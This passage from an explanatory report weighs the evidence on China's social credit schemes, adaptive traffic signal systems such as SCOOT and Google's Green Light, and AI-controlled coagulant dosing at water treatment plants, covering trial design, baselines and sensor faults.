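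Such texts show what officials may do, but practice can differ. The ban on private information suggests that some local schemes had been using it, but is weak evidence that they have stopped. In The China Project's *Why the law matters in China, with Jeremy Daum*, the Yale legal scholar, who runs a site translating Chinese laws, criticises the "techno-authoritarian" account of China. Reading the laws closely is a good way to test the claim that China has a national score, because thousands of offices could hardly apply one without written rules, but it reveals little about what the security services do with the data.

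### Shaming, errors and surveillance

Some punishments reach people who did nothing wrong. In July 2018 a district court in Hebei province proposed that seven private schools refuse the children of listed debtors and remove any already enrolled. According to a Chinese news headline that China Justice Observer cites, 23 debtors then paid more than 1.4 million yuan. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges to interpret the restriction on expensive schools precisely, but did not abolish the restriction.

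Public shaming is also hard to reverse. Researchers at the University of Cologne point out that a blacklisted person's name may appear in public places as well as online, and that other people can share screenshots. A later correction does not change those copies. Credit repair begins with correcting a breach, so it is little help to someone who was listed by mistake and has committed none. That person has to challenge the record instead. Meritown lets residents appeal online, but Liu and Rona-Tas found that the rules were often vague, and it is difficult to prove that an official has misapplied a vague rule.

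The link to surveillance is harder to assess. Under the 2025 guidelines, agencies share data by default and withhold it only as an exception. Meritown's penalties for petitioners and its police monitoring of low scorers are good evidence that a local government can use such a scheme against people who complain. They do not establish that the schemes feed a national surveillance system, and the published rules are unlikely to settle that question.

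### What Chinese people think of it

Kostka (2019), in *China’s Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed people across several regions. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80 per cent approved of the systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people were the most favourable.

Many respondents knew little about the government schemes. While 43 per cent lived in a place with a local government pilot, only 11 per cent of those, or fewer than 5 in 100 of all respondents, knew they were part of one. The approval must rest mostly on other things, such as commercial scores or the general idea of social credit. Kostka wrote in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* that three-quarters of respondents thought Chinese society had a trust problem and that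 social credit would be a good way to tackle it. Most were convinced that the intelligence services could see their data anyway.

Fear may also have inflated the figures. In Good Authority, Kostka argued that respondents were probably not falsifying their answers, because in-depth interviews with users gave similar results. This is only a partial check, since someone afraid to criticise the government in a survey may be just as afraid in an interview. A later study by Liu offers somewhat better evidence. It found that Communist Party members and others with closer ties to the state were less likely to support the systems, according to SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*. If people were simply giving the politically safe answer, Party members would probably give it most often. They may resent the extra scrutiny, and Meritown's rules examined government staff in more detail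 than other residents.

Censorship affects opinion even when people answer honestly. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, ran an experiment with 750 college students in three regions and told some of them how the state could use the system for repression. This lowered support by 12 per cent, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*. Most people would rarely see such information, because only 2.8 per cent of 650 state media reports included anything negative about the system. The experiment covered only students, who may not react as older people would. Those who had just read about repression also had more reason to hide their disapproval, so the true fall in support may have been larger.

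## Traffic signals: evidence from street trials

Anyone with a car and a stopwatch can check whether new signal timings shorten a journey, whereas Rongcheng's points have no error rate. Engineers have made such checks for decades on adaptive signal control, in which traffic lights adjust their timings to measured traffic instead of following a preset plan. The British system, SCOOT, is described in unusual detail in public sources. It was first installed commercially in Maidstone in 1980, according to the University of Leeds' *SCOOT, UK*, and its owner now says more than 350 towns and cities use it.

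### How SCOOT adjusts the lights

SCOOT's upstream detectors are wire loops under the road surface, ideally placed just past the previous junction. A loop there detects passing vehicles and also shows when a queue is close to blocking that junction.

The computer stores each loop's readings as a cyclic flow profile, a bar chart of how traffic varies over one signal cycle. It blends new readings with earlier ones so that one unusual cycle does not distort the chart. A tall block in the chart means that most vehicles arrive in a platoon, a group released by the previous signal. The next signal can let the whole platoon through if it turns green at the right moment. A flat profile means that vehicles arrive evenly, so coordinating the two signals gains little, even in heavy traffic.

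The computer uses the profiles to estimate the queue at every stop line, then adds the queues into a performance index. The index would be zero if no vehicle had to wait. Three optimisers then adjust the split, the offset and the cycle time. *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1995), a British government Traffic Advisory Leaflet for highway authorities, gives the size of their adjustments.

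The split is the division of green time between the roads at a junction. A few seconds before each change of lights, the split optimiser compares changing on schedule with changing 1 to 4 seconds earlier or later. It picks the option that gives the lowest degree of saturation on the junction's most heavily loaded approach. The degree of saturation is the traffic flow as a share of the most that the green time could let through:

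saturation = (flow × cycle) / (saturation flow × green),

where the saturation flow is the rate at which a queue drives off on green.

Suppose two roads cross, one carrying 600 vehicles an hour and the other 400, each with a saturation flow of 1,800. In an 80-second cycle, each road gets 35 seconds of green, and the light changes take up the other 10. The busier road's saturation is (600 × 80) / (1,800 × 35) = 0.76, and the quieter road's is 0.51. Moving 4 seconds of green to the busier road gives 0.68 and 0.57. This lowers the higher figure, so SCOOT makes the change. If the flows stayed the same, the greens would settle at about 42 and 28 seconds, where both roads are at 0.63 and any further move would raise the saturation of one of them.

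SCOOT applies the full change only to the current cycle and carries a smaller part of it forward, so a chance burst of traffic has little lasting effect, while the response to a real shift in demand builds up over several minutes. Hunt and colleagues calculated that a network of 50 junctions would need about 6,000 split decisions an hour. In their experience, two-thirds of these left the timing unchanged.

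The offset is the time between a green at one junction and the matching green at the next. Once per cycle, the offset optimiser tests moving a junction's whole sequence 4 seconds earlier or later. It keeps whichever timing gives the lowest performance index on the streets linking the junction to its neighbours.

Signals in the same part of town share a cycle time to stay in step, although quiet junctions can run at half of it. Every few minutes, the cycle optimiser can lengthen or shorten the cycle by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, with a target of about 90 per cent saturation at the busiest junction. Serious congestion becomes likely as saturation approaches 100 per cent. A longer cycle lets more vehicles through because less time is lost to light changes. If the junction in the example were the busiest in its group, its cycle would shorten. At 40 seconds, a typical minimum, greens of 18 and 12 seconds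 would put both roads at 74 per cent saturation, still below the target, and the reds would be much shorter.

By following the traffic in small steps, SCOOT avoids the need to forecast it far ahead, which earlier systems could not do well. Those systems switched from one complete plan to another, which disrupts traffic for a cycle or more. A new plan had to run for at least 10 or 15 minutes for its benefits to outweigh the disruption, so the computer had to forecast traffic for that whole period. Random variation in traffic makes such forecasts poor.

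Engineers still fix the order in which approaches get a green light, partly because Hunt and colleagues thought an unpredictable order might cause accidents. Engineers also set the minimum green times, and a separate conflict monitor or similar safeguard stops the lights from showing green to crossing streams of traffic at the same time.

### SCATS and stored plans

SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, has detectors at the stop line that measure how fully traffic uses each green. It adjusts the cycle time from these measurements but selects its splits and offsets from plans that engineers stored in advance. SCOOT has no stored plans and keeps adjusting the plan it is running. Stored plans limit the signals to combinations that an engineer has checked, but the plans must be prepared and kept up to date.

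The 1999 edition of the Traffic Advisory Leaflet rates early systems that selected whole signal plans as worse than fixed plans switched by time of day. SCATS makes finer adjustments than those early systems because it chooses splits and offsets separately and can revise them from cycle to cycle.

Abdel-Rahim (1998), in *Analysis of Adaptive Signal Control Strategies in Urban Corridors*, studied the adaptive system SCATS on Orchard Lake Road in Michigan and simulated a similar road. In the simulation, adaptive control cut total travel time by 2 to 6 per cent compared with optimised fixed-time signals, and the field results for SCATS fell within that range. But adaptive control did not significantly outperform coordinated actuated signals, which follow a shared plan and adjust the length of some greens in response to detected vehicles. Abdel-Rahim concluded that this older, simpler technique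 might have done as well on Orchard Lake Road.

### The trials in Glasgow and Coventry

The laboratory that designed SCOOT also ran its main early trials, which is a reason for caution. But the trials compared SCOOT with much better signal control than most towns had. Engineers drew up new fixed-time plans for the comparison using TRANSYT, a program that searches for the timings with the least delay. In Glasgow they worked from fresh traffic counts, then checked and adjusted the plans on the street. An earlier Glasgow experiment had found that TRANSYT plans raised average speeds by about 16 per cent over the previous signal control.

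Each method ran for about ten working days. In every period of the day, four cars with recording equipment drove 16 fixed routes, keeping to the average speed of the traffic around them. Start times varied so that no route was always driven at the same time. Because a busy day can make any system look bad, the researchers adjusted journey times for traffic volume where the data allowed.

| Area | Signals | Journey time | Delay at signals |
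|---|---|---|---|
| Central Glasgow, 1979 | 40 | 6% shorter | 12% less |
| Foleshill Road, Coventry | 9 | 5.5% shorter | 27% less |
| Spon End, Coventry | 13 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first two areas had nearly the same percentage saving in journey time but very different percentage savings in delay. Waiting at signals made up roughly half of the journey time in central Glasgow, where signals stood about 113 metres apart, and roughly a fifth on Foleshill Road, where they stood about 300 metres apart. A similar saving in journey time was therefore a much larger share of the delay on Foleshill Road. Percentages from two suppliers are comparable only if both are for journey time or both are for delay.

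The gains also varied by time of day. In Glasgow, SCOOT brought no improvement in the morning peak. Its largest gain there, a cut in delay of about 27 per cent, came on St Vincent Street between the peaks, when parked lorries caused unpredictable blockages.

In Spon End, SCOOT shortened journeys through much of the area, but delays at two junctions cancelled out the gain. At one, it ran a green for right-turning traffic in every cycle, although few drivers needed it outside the morning peak, and journeys through the junction took 15 per cent longer. At the other, engineers had chosen too long a cycle, so the main traffic lost too much green each time a pedestrian pressed the button, and evening journeys took 11 per cent longer. After the engineers corrected the settings, a survey of number plates found that the first junction was only 2 per cent slower than under the old control and the second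 was 3 per cent faster.

Hunt and colleagues estimated that with these corrections Spon End would have shown a 5 per cent saving in delay, although this was not statistically significant. The null result is safer to quote, because the researchers made the estimate after seeing what had gone wrong. The choice makes little difference to their overall figure of about 12 per cent. Weighted by the number of signals, the average saving across the three areas is 12 per cent if Spon End counts as zero and 13 per cent if it counts as 5 per cent.

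### Why the baseline matters

Fixed signal plans can become much less effective as they age. In Leicester, engineers replaced plans that were about six years old with new fixed plans, and journey times fell by about 16 per cent without any adaptive control. Hunt and colleagues inferred that delay rises by 4 or 5 per cent for each year a plan ages, while another study's estimate was about 3 per cent.

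Even the lower rate has a large effect on a trial's result. Suppose drivers lose 100 hours a day under a new fixed plan and 88 under SCOOT, a saving of 12 per cent. If the delay under the fixed plan grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach about 113 hours after four years. SCOOT would then appear to save 22 per cent, even though drivers would still lose 88 hours a day under it.

Many later trials used a city's existing signal plans as the baseline. In Toronto in 1993, SCOOT cut delay by 14 per cent compared with the existing plans, according to the British leaflets. The US Department of Transportation's *In Toronto, Canada, an adaptive signal control system reduced travel time* (2000) reports 17 per cent less delay and 8 per cent less travel time for a system of 75 junctions. According to the leaflets, updating Toronto's fixed plans would have taken 30 person-years, so some of those plans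 may well have been old. The leaflets also report a 61 per cent fall in delay after a baseball game. Old plans probably explain less of that result, because even a new plan for an ordinary evening suits a stadium crowd badly.

The opposite approach is to temporarily switch off an adaptive system that is already in use. The Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, published in 2013, describes a test of this kind in Mesa, Arizona. The city had been running an adaptive system for over a year, then went back to coordinated plans for about 30 days. Traffic volumes were about the same in both conditions.

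To compare adaptive with coordinated control, cars with satellite positioning drove eight routes, usually 20 to 30 times under each method. Average travel times did not differ consistently between the two. With so few runs, the test could easily have missed a difference of a few per cent. But roadside readers also tracked Bluetooth devices in passing vehicles, with more than 4,000 matches on each of six routes, and those average times were also nearly equal. The Bluetooth times did not include the wait at the last junction of each route.

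In other measurements in Mesa, adaptive control did get a given number of vehicles through noticeably sooner at one counting point, and it had a small advantage at four others. It also favoured one direction of the main road over the other, although the city wanted good coordination in both directions.

Percentages from the same test can mislead. On Sundays at the quietest junction, adaptive control at times improved one measure of how well traffic used the green time by over 60 per cent. This happened early in the morning and late in the evening, when only one or two vehicles arrived in each cycle, so the total benefit was negligible.

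Adaptive control can also make traffic worse. The Federal Highway Administration's list of past evaluations includes a 1999 study from Omaha, Nebraska, where an adaptive system called SPOT increased travel time, delay and stops on a road with sudden changes in traffic, although adaptive control was supposed to help most in those conditions.

### Tuning and novelty

*Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) compared two commercial systems with the signal plans they replaced on eight main roads. Travel time fell by 9 per cent on average. Traffic got worse on Newberry Road in Gainesville, and the system there was removed.

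Sites where the vendor installed the system and did the first tuning performed better. This is to be expected, since a vendor's engineers know their own product, but part of the gain may come from specialists spending days on a road's signals. The same attention might have improved the old plans too. The Glasgow trial was a fairer comparison because engineers had also worked carefully on the fixed plans.

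A new system also has new detectors, trained staff and a supplier who wants it to succeed. Signal staff in Florida told the researchers that adaptive control needs regular checks of detectors and cameras, software updates and at least five days of training. If a city stops paying for these, a saving measured in the first months may fade. Mesa's weak result after more than a year fits this explanation, but one site is not enough to establish it.

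Drivers also adapt, so a faster road may attract traffic from other routes or encourage longer journeys. A ten-day survey will miss most of that. The best check would be to repeat the Mesa test every year or two, which costs little once the equipment is in place.

### Green Light and other recent systems

Google's Green Light uses the movements of phones that use Google Maps to work out how a junction's signals currently operate, then suggests changes, such as moving 5 seconds from one green to another. It does not control the signals itself. City engineers decide whether to make the change, and Google reports on its effect a few weeks later.

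In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, writes that the city has tried the suggestions at more than a quarter of its 900 signals since 2024. Delay fell by an average of 13 per cent at the changed junctions. Engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made things worse.

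Franklin-Hodge does not say whether the average includes the reversed changes. If it covers only the changes that Boston kept, and the others had no effect before engineers reversed them, the average for all the changes tried would be about 9 per cent. Keeping the changes that look good after a few weeks also tends to exaggerate the gain, because some of them will have coincided with a period of light traffic. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* gives a similar figure, 13.5 per cent, for the pilot's second phase. The city evaluated that phase with INRIX, a traffic data company, so the figure does not rest on Google's measurements alone.

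Google says its system could reduce stops by up to 30 per cent. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that the company had assessed 70 junctions, most without adaptive control. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan who is developing a rival system, got a similar result in a Michigan town. He gave it little weight because such results are "all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to" and the town's fixed signal plans were out of date.

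Vancouver joined Green Light on 17 July 2026 for a pilot that runs to the end of 2027. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that the city pays nothing, treats the suggestions as advice and can leave with 60 days' notice. Google gets no connection to the signal system, so someone who broke into Google's systems could not use one to change the lights. Vancouver chose Google without seeking competing bids because the service depends on the company's own map data and closed software. Google will measure the effect of its own suggestions, so the city would do well to commission a separate check, as Boston did.

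The Californian town of San Anselmo uses an AI controller to run the traffic signals at its busiest junction, the Hub. Cameras track vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The controller simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a list of allowed plans, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). The department reports that time spent in traffic fell by about 30 per cent, saving drivers 91 hours in total.

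The evidence for the 30 per cent figure is weak. According to Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?*, it comes from a first analysis by the vendor, Roundabout Technologies, and applies to peak hours. Scott Schneider, a town official, called the data imperfect and said the town was redoing its traffic study to get a like-for-like comparison. The previous study dated from 2023, two years before the new controller. The town estimates that the controller saves just over 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, or about 5 seconds each. It costs $12,000 a year to run, so even a much smaller saving might be worthwhile.

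*TRL unveils world's first AI-powered urban traffic control system* (Norman, 2025) reports the launch in September 2025 of SCOOT 8 AI, a version of SCOOT that forecasts traffic. TRL Software, its developer, says that it predicts conditions up to 30 minutes ahead and shortens journeys by up to 15 per cent compared with current systems. SCOOT's original designers considered it an advantage that the system did not need such forecasts. Better prediction may have changed that, but the launch announcement cites no street trial. On a road like Foleshill Road, where delay was about a fifth of the journey, a 15 per cent saving would require removing three-quarters of the delay. The saving is more plausible in a congested centre like Glasgow's, where it would require removing about 30 per cent of the delay.

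### Faulty detectors and moved queues

An adaptive signal works well only if its detectors do. If a loop keeps registering a vehicle that isn't there, the controller may give green time to an empty road. In Boston, some of Green Light's suggestions were responses to broken detectors or wrongly configured plans. The remedy in those cases was to repair the equipment, so the improvement that followed is weak evidence of the quality of Google's timings.

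SCOOT changes signal timings in small steps, so one bad reading is unlikely to do much harm. It usually detects and ignores a faulty loop before the timings go badly wrong. Since 1996 it has also been able to replace the missing data with past readings from the same place. The system then works more like an old fixed plan on that street and may miss an accident or a sudden queue.

A signal can also shorten one queue by lengthening another. In the Florida study, queues on the main roads fell by 16 per cent while those on the side streets grew by 17 per cent. About as many vehicles got through from the side streets as before, but their drivers waited longer. This may be worthwhile if the main road carries far more people. But test cars that drive only along the main road will not record the longer waits on the side streets.

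Engineers sometimes move a queue on purpose. SCOOT's "gating" function holds traffic back on roads with room for it, so that queues do not block a critical junction. Kingston, in south-west London, used it to keep its one-way system from locking up. Green Light does not analyse a whole network, and Franklin-Hodge warns that improving one junction could push a queue to another with less space.

### What the signal should optimise

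SCOOT's original performance index counted vehicles, so a full bus counted the same as a car carrying one person. The index also depends on how engineers weigh stops against delay. Hunt and colleagues say engineers who want to save the most fuel should count each stop as about 20 seconds of delay, which slightly lengthens the total wait. Later versions let engineers favour particular streets or give priority to buses. In London trials, bus priority saved 3 to 5 seconds per bus at each junction.

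Pedestrians entered the original system mainly through limits such as minimum crossing times. The optimiser had to respect these limits but gained nothing by shortening a pedestrian's wait. The effect is easy to calculate for a crossing with one green period per cycle. Someone who arrives at a random moment waits on average

(time without a green)² / (2 × cycle).

If pedestrians can set off during 10 seconds of each cycle, their average wait is about 31 seconds with an 80-second cycle (70²/160) and about 50 seconds with a 120-second cycle. A longer cycle may reduce vehicle delay at a busy junction, and it would then look like a success in a trial that measured only vehicles.

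The evidence for Green Light has the same gap. Google told Scientific American that it had chosen test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, cycle lanes and busy pedestrian crossings, so the early results give little evidence of how it performs on streets that have them. Engineers in Manchester often ignored Green Light's suggestions because they had deliberately timed the lights to help buses or keep through traffic out of residential areas. Boston gives pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot road, however much traffic is waiting. Franklin-Hodge argues that such trade-offs are policy choices and that smarter software cannot settle them.

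Some cities now use signals to slow traffic. McMurray (2026), in *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights*, describes signals in Albuquerque and Portland that stay red until a vehicle approaches and turn green much earlier for drivers within the speed limit. At the first junction Portland tested, the average speed fell from 39 to 30 miles an hour, the legal limit. Albuquerque credits its signals with a large drop in crashes, although a drop on one road could partly reflect chance or other changes. These signals might look like a failure if judged only by vehicle delay, the measure used in most of the trials above.

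## Water treatment: evidence from working plants

A waterworks that draws from a river has to treat water that changes with the weather. A storm can wash in enough soil to make the water much cloudier within hours. Most of the particles are too small to settle, and their electrical charges keep them from sticking together. A coagulant, usually an aluminium or iron salt, overcomes this repulsion, so the particles form clumps that sink in a settling tank. Sand filters catch most of what is left, and chlorine or another disinfectant kills remaining microbes.

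A plant that treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour with 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre needs 30 kilograms of coagulant an hour. Deciding whether the dose should be 30 milligrams per litre or 40 is harder. Liu (2016), in *Enhancement of Coagulant Dosing Control in Water and Wastewater Treatment Processes*, explains that the right dose depends on turbidity, acidity, temperature, dissolved organic matter and other factors, and that there is no generally accepted formula for it.

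Most plants rely on the jar test. Laboratory staff stir different doses of coagulant into samples of the raw water, let the clumps settle and look for the smallest dose that leaves the water clear enough. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that operators at K-water, South Korea's state water company, took over 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change when they worked this way. *Fuzzy model identification and control system design for coagulation chemical dosing* (Chen and Hou, 2006) reports that when the river changes quickly, the result usually comes too late, so operators often add a large dose to be safe.

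Too little coagulant lets particles and microbes through to the filters, which then clog sooner. Too much wastes money, produces extra sludge and makes the water more acidic, which can corrode pipes. Too much can also make the water cloudier. *Moringa oleifera and Polyaluminum Chloride* cites tests of a plant-based coagulant in which turbidity rose again above the best dose because the particles stopped sticking together. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) notes that too little chlorine leaves harmful microbes alive, while too much creates by-products linked to cancer and heart disease.

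### From operators' rules to neural networks

Fuzzy control suited water plants because skilled operators could run them well even though nobody could write down the equations. Tong, Beck and Latten (1979), in *Fuzzy Control of the Activated Sludge Wastewater Treatment Process*, wrote 20 fuzzy rules for a process in which microbes digest sewage in an aerated tank. The rules came from Latten's experience managing a sewage works in Norwich, England.

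Tong and his two co-authors tested the rules only in a simulation, which covered 25 days and included disturbances recorded at the works. The controller could act every four hours, and it kept two main measures of pollution within their limits except on three occasions. It also had a plain design fault, because its rules responded to the amount of sludge in the tank but not to whether that amount was rising or falling. Corrections therefore continued long after they were needed. The researchers warned that simulations of such biological processes were still close to primitive.

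Fuji Electric, a Japanese manufacturer, began a fuzzy control project for drinking water treatment in about 1980. Hirota (1994), in *Industrial Applications and Education on Fuzzy Systems in Japan*, says that a new operator usually needed more than five years to become an expert, partly because the effect of a chemical dose took a few hours to appear. In a trial in the city of Akita, ten rules were enough to reproduce the experts' operation. Regular use followed a few years later in Sagamihara. By 1990 the company reported a dosing system in service, and its *Fuzzy Control technology* (1990) lists less work for operators and lower chemical use among the results. Fuji Electric sold such controllers, so its list is weaker evidence than a measured comparison.

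Neural networks removed the need to interview experts, because they could learn from plant records. *Real-Time Water Treatment Process Control with Artificial Neural Networks* (Zhang and Stanley, 1999) describes a network trained at the University of Alberta on nearly 2,000 sets of process data. The network predicted suitable doses of activated carbon and alum, a common coagulant. Zhang and Stanley proposed it as the core of a controller, but good predictions are more preliminary evidence than a year of running the pumps.

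Chen and Hou combined the two approaches at a plant that supplies more than a million people around Taipei. They took records of successful dosing from 2001 to 2004 and fitted a curve for one common coagulant:

dose = 5.47 + 0.353T − 0.00156T² + 0.0000023T³,

where the dose is in milligrams per litre and T is the turbidity of the raw water, between 3 and 400 NTU. NTU is a unit based on how much light the particles scatter, and water at 5 NTU looks slightly cloudy in a glass. The curve gives 7.2 milligrams per litre at 5 NTU and 19.5 at 50 NTU.

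This is feedforward control. The raw-water sensor is about 90 minutes upstream of the dosing point, so the controller waits before changing the dose, for 80 minutes if turbidity is rising and 100 minutes if it is falling. It also gets feedback from the settled water every 100 minutes. When the river is steady but the settled water is getting cloudier, the controller raises the dose by up to 40 per cent, using fuzzy rules based on operators' habits. When the settled water is not getting cloudier, it lowers the dose by 1 milligram per litre and checks again. The dose must stay between 0.8 and 1.4 times the value from the curve.

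Chen and Hou describe two days of operation in detail. In January 2005, with the river at 5 NTU, the dose fell from 9 to 6.5 milligrams per litre while the settled water stayed at 1.5 NTU. One evening in February, the settled water began to cloud and the dose rose from 6.3 to 7.5 milligrams per litre. Turbidity then fell from 1.3 to 1.0 NTU. The rules worked as intended in both cases, but there was no second line under the old control for comparison, so it is unknown how much better they worked than the operators.

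### A fouled sensor

The Taipei rules are published in enough detail to work out how a faulty sensor would affect the dose. Suppose the river is at 50 NTU and dirt on the sensor makes it read 100. The table covers this case and the opposite fault, in which the sensor reads half the true value. Doses are in milligrams per litre.

| | Correct reading, 50 NTU | Sensor reads 100 | Sensor reads 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
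| Dose from the curve | 19.5 | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| Lowest dose allowed | 15.6 | 22.0 | 10.7 |
| Highest dose allowed | 27.3 | 38.4 | 18.7 |

With the doubled reading, a plant treating 1,000 cubic metres an hour would add 8 kilograms too much coagulant every hour. If the water still settled well, feedback would lower the dose by 1 milligram per litre every 100 minutes. After about ten hours the dose would reach 22.0 milligrams per litre and stop there, still 13 per cent too high. The limits can't fix the error because the controller calculates them from the same faulty reading.

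The outcome could be worse if the overdose itself makes the settled water cloudier. Under the rules, rising turbidity means too little coagulant, so the controller would add more. The dose would keep rising until it reached the upper limit, which is nearly twice the right dose.

A sensor that reads half the true value is more dangerous to health, because the water gets too little coagulant. Feedback would probably raise the dose to the limit of 18.7 within a few hours. That is only 4 per cent short, but cloudier water would reach the filters before then.

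Ordinary checks may miss both faults. At a waterworks in Haining, in eastern China, Liu's controller accepted any raw-water turbidity between 30 and 250 NTU, so a false reading of 100 NTU would pass. It also checked that the readings were still changing, which detects a dead sensor but not a dirty one.

Liu's improved check uses a model to predict the turbidity of the settled water from the raw-water readings and the dose. A large gap between the prediction and the measurement suggests a faulty sensor at the inlet. This should catch many doubled readings, but only after the water has passed through the settling tank, commonly two to six hours later. A storm unlike any in the records could also produce a large gap when every sensor is working. A second turbidity sensor at the inlet would reveal a fault sooner, and a fixed upper limit on the dose, in milligrams per litre, would hold even if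 dirt or an intruder caused a false reading.

### What plants have saved

The strength of the evidence for a reported saving depends on how much control the model had over the pump. In a retrospective study, researchers run the model on old records and never apply its doses. In an advisory study, operators see the model's suggestion and decide whether to follow it. In a closed-loop study, the model sets the pump directly.

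Liu's work in Haining is the best documented closed-loop test covered here. The research was Norwegian, and Doscon, a Norwegian company, funded it and supplied the controller. The plant has two parallel treatment lines fed by the same river. Liu first ran the model for about six weeks without using its doses, comparing them with the operators' doses. Then, for a year from April 2012, the model set the dose on one line, while operators ran the other as before, using a dose proportional to flow that they adjusted after jar tests.

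The model's line used 10 per cent less coagulant on average. Monthly turbidity averaged about 2.1 NTU on both lines, so the saving did not come from accepting cloudier water. Some of it probably came from the second and third months, when the operators' line produced clearer water than the plant's target required.

Comparing two lines at the same time avoids the main weakness of before-and-after comparisons, which is that the weather can differ between the two periods. Swapping the lines halfway through would have strengthened the test by also accounting for any difference in how well the tanks settled.

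Liu also found that turbidity on the model's line became steadier over the year and suggested that retraining on more data was the reason. Turbidity varied more than on the operators' line in each of the first five months and less in each of the last six. But the first five months, from late April to late September, included the summer storms, so calmer weather later may explain some of the improvement.

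The model failed during the 2012 storms. Settled water became too cloudy, the model did not respond, and operators had to switch to manual control. Liu retrained it on data that included those storms, but it failed again during storms in 2013. The plant could use the model safely because its operators still knew how to dose by hand.

Liu then added feedback from the settled water and used past records to estimate the effect. At a Norwegian sewage works, the new version would have used 9.2 per cent less coagulant than the old one. In Haining, where the old version had often given too little, the new one would have used 2.6 per cent more, which shows that better control can increase the cost of coagulant.

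| Test | Comparison | Coagulant saved |
|---|---|---|
| Haining, 2012–13 | Parallel line run by operators, one year | 10% |
| KICT, South Korea, 2025 | Previous methods, 12 weeks | 6.9% |
| K-water, South Korea | Company's own figure for chemicals | 4% |
| Hybrid model in a drinking-water plant | 2023 against 2021 | 28% |
| Reaction model | On-site evaluation | 34% |

The 28 per cent comes from *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing* (2025). The dose fell by 7.83 milligrams per litre, so the plant must have used about 28 milligrams per litre in 2021. If the river was cleaner in 2023, or operators in 2021 had been adding a generous safety margin, the software caused only part of the fall. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (2025) reports the 34 per cent and states that earlier models based on past data save at most 10 per cent.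 That limit seems too low, since Liu cites a saving of more than 31 per cent at a sewage works with an earlier version of the Haining system.

As with traffic signals, differences in baseline probably explain much of the spread, because a plant that habitually overdoses has more to save. A saving of 4 to 10 per cent seems reasonable to expect for a river plant with competent operators, though the estimate is based on a handful of sites.

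### Recent deployments

South Korea has gone furthest in letting models control the pumps. Shin reports that K-water has installed its system at 43 plants. The software classifies raw water into ten types, based on conditions such as heavy rain or excessive algae, then predicts a dose and sets it automatically. Its algorithms run every one to five minutes. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* confirms that the AI operates equipment and says the pilot, at Hwaseong, was completed in April 2022. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in setting the doses as minimal, but lists 25 employees at Hwaseong.

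Chemicals account for a fairly small part of the savings K-water claims. Shin puts the chemical savings at $1.94 million a year, or about $45,000 for each of the 43 plants. Inspections account for $3.15 million and electricity for $1.44 million. The total, nearly $6.8 million a year, would repay the project's $34.6 million budget in about five years if running costs did not rise. These are K-water's own figures, and the company hopes to export the technology.

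Other Korean systems also act on their own. The one at Daejeon's Wolpyeong plant began full operation in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Seoul also uses AI to dose coagulant automatically, according to a Taiwanese water company's visit report, *參加2024年亞洲自來水事業人力資源網絡會議* (蔡, 李 and colleagues, 2025). Busan Metropolitan City plans a system for its rebuilt Myeongjang plant, where construction is due to start in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029.

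KICT, a Korean state research institute, adds a check before the chemical dose reaches the water. Seven models predict the dose every hour, and the system tests the result in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that turbidity stayed at or below 1 NTU during the 12-week test. The twin can catch a dose that is plainly wrong for conditions it simulates well. But if the twin was built from the same records as the models, it may be wrong during the same storms as they are.

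In the United States, a 31-month project announced in March 2026 will develop tools that advise operators at two wastewater plants, according to Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations*. A second project will test machine-learning control of disinfection at full scale, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a research simulator designed to advise operators. It predicts the effects of a planned setting in about 1.2 seconds. Operators can compare several options before a shift and then make the change themselves.

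Controlling chlorine across a whole city's pipes is at an earlier stage. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes controllers that a program improved by repeated selection, the way breeders improve a crop. In simulation they balanced safety, cost and steady dosing better than the alternatives tested. Cognizant, whose laboratory did the work, argues that nobody can test new controllers on a live water network. Testing can be possible at a treatment plant, as at Haining, where operators can test on one line while watching the other. A pipe network has no duplicate to test on, and its water reaches the tap without further filtering.

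### Why a good fit is not enough

Many papers evaluate a dosing model by R², the share of the variation in past doses that the model reproduces. Liu's first Haining model scored 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. But operators chose those past doses, which may not have been what the water needed. If operators always added 10 per cent too much, a model with a perfect score would do the same.

Chen and Hou reduced this problem by using only records of successful dosing, but they did not eliminate it, because an excessive dose usually gives clear water too and so counts as a success. In Liu's passive test, some disagreements between the model and the operators were encouraging. When the settled water was clearer than the target, the operators had evidently added too much, and the model's dose was lower. Matching the operators' doses in those cases would have raised the model's R² but repeated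 their mistake.

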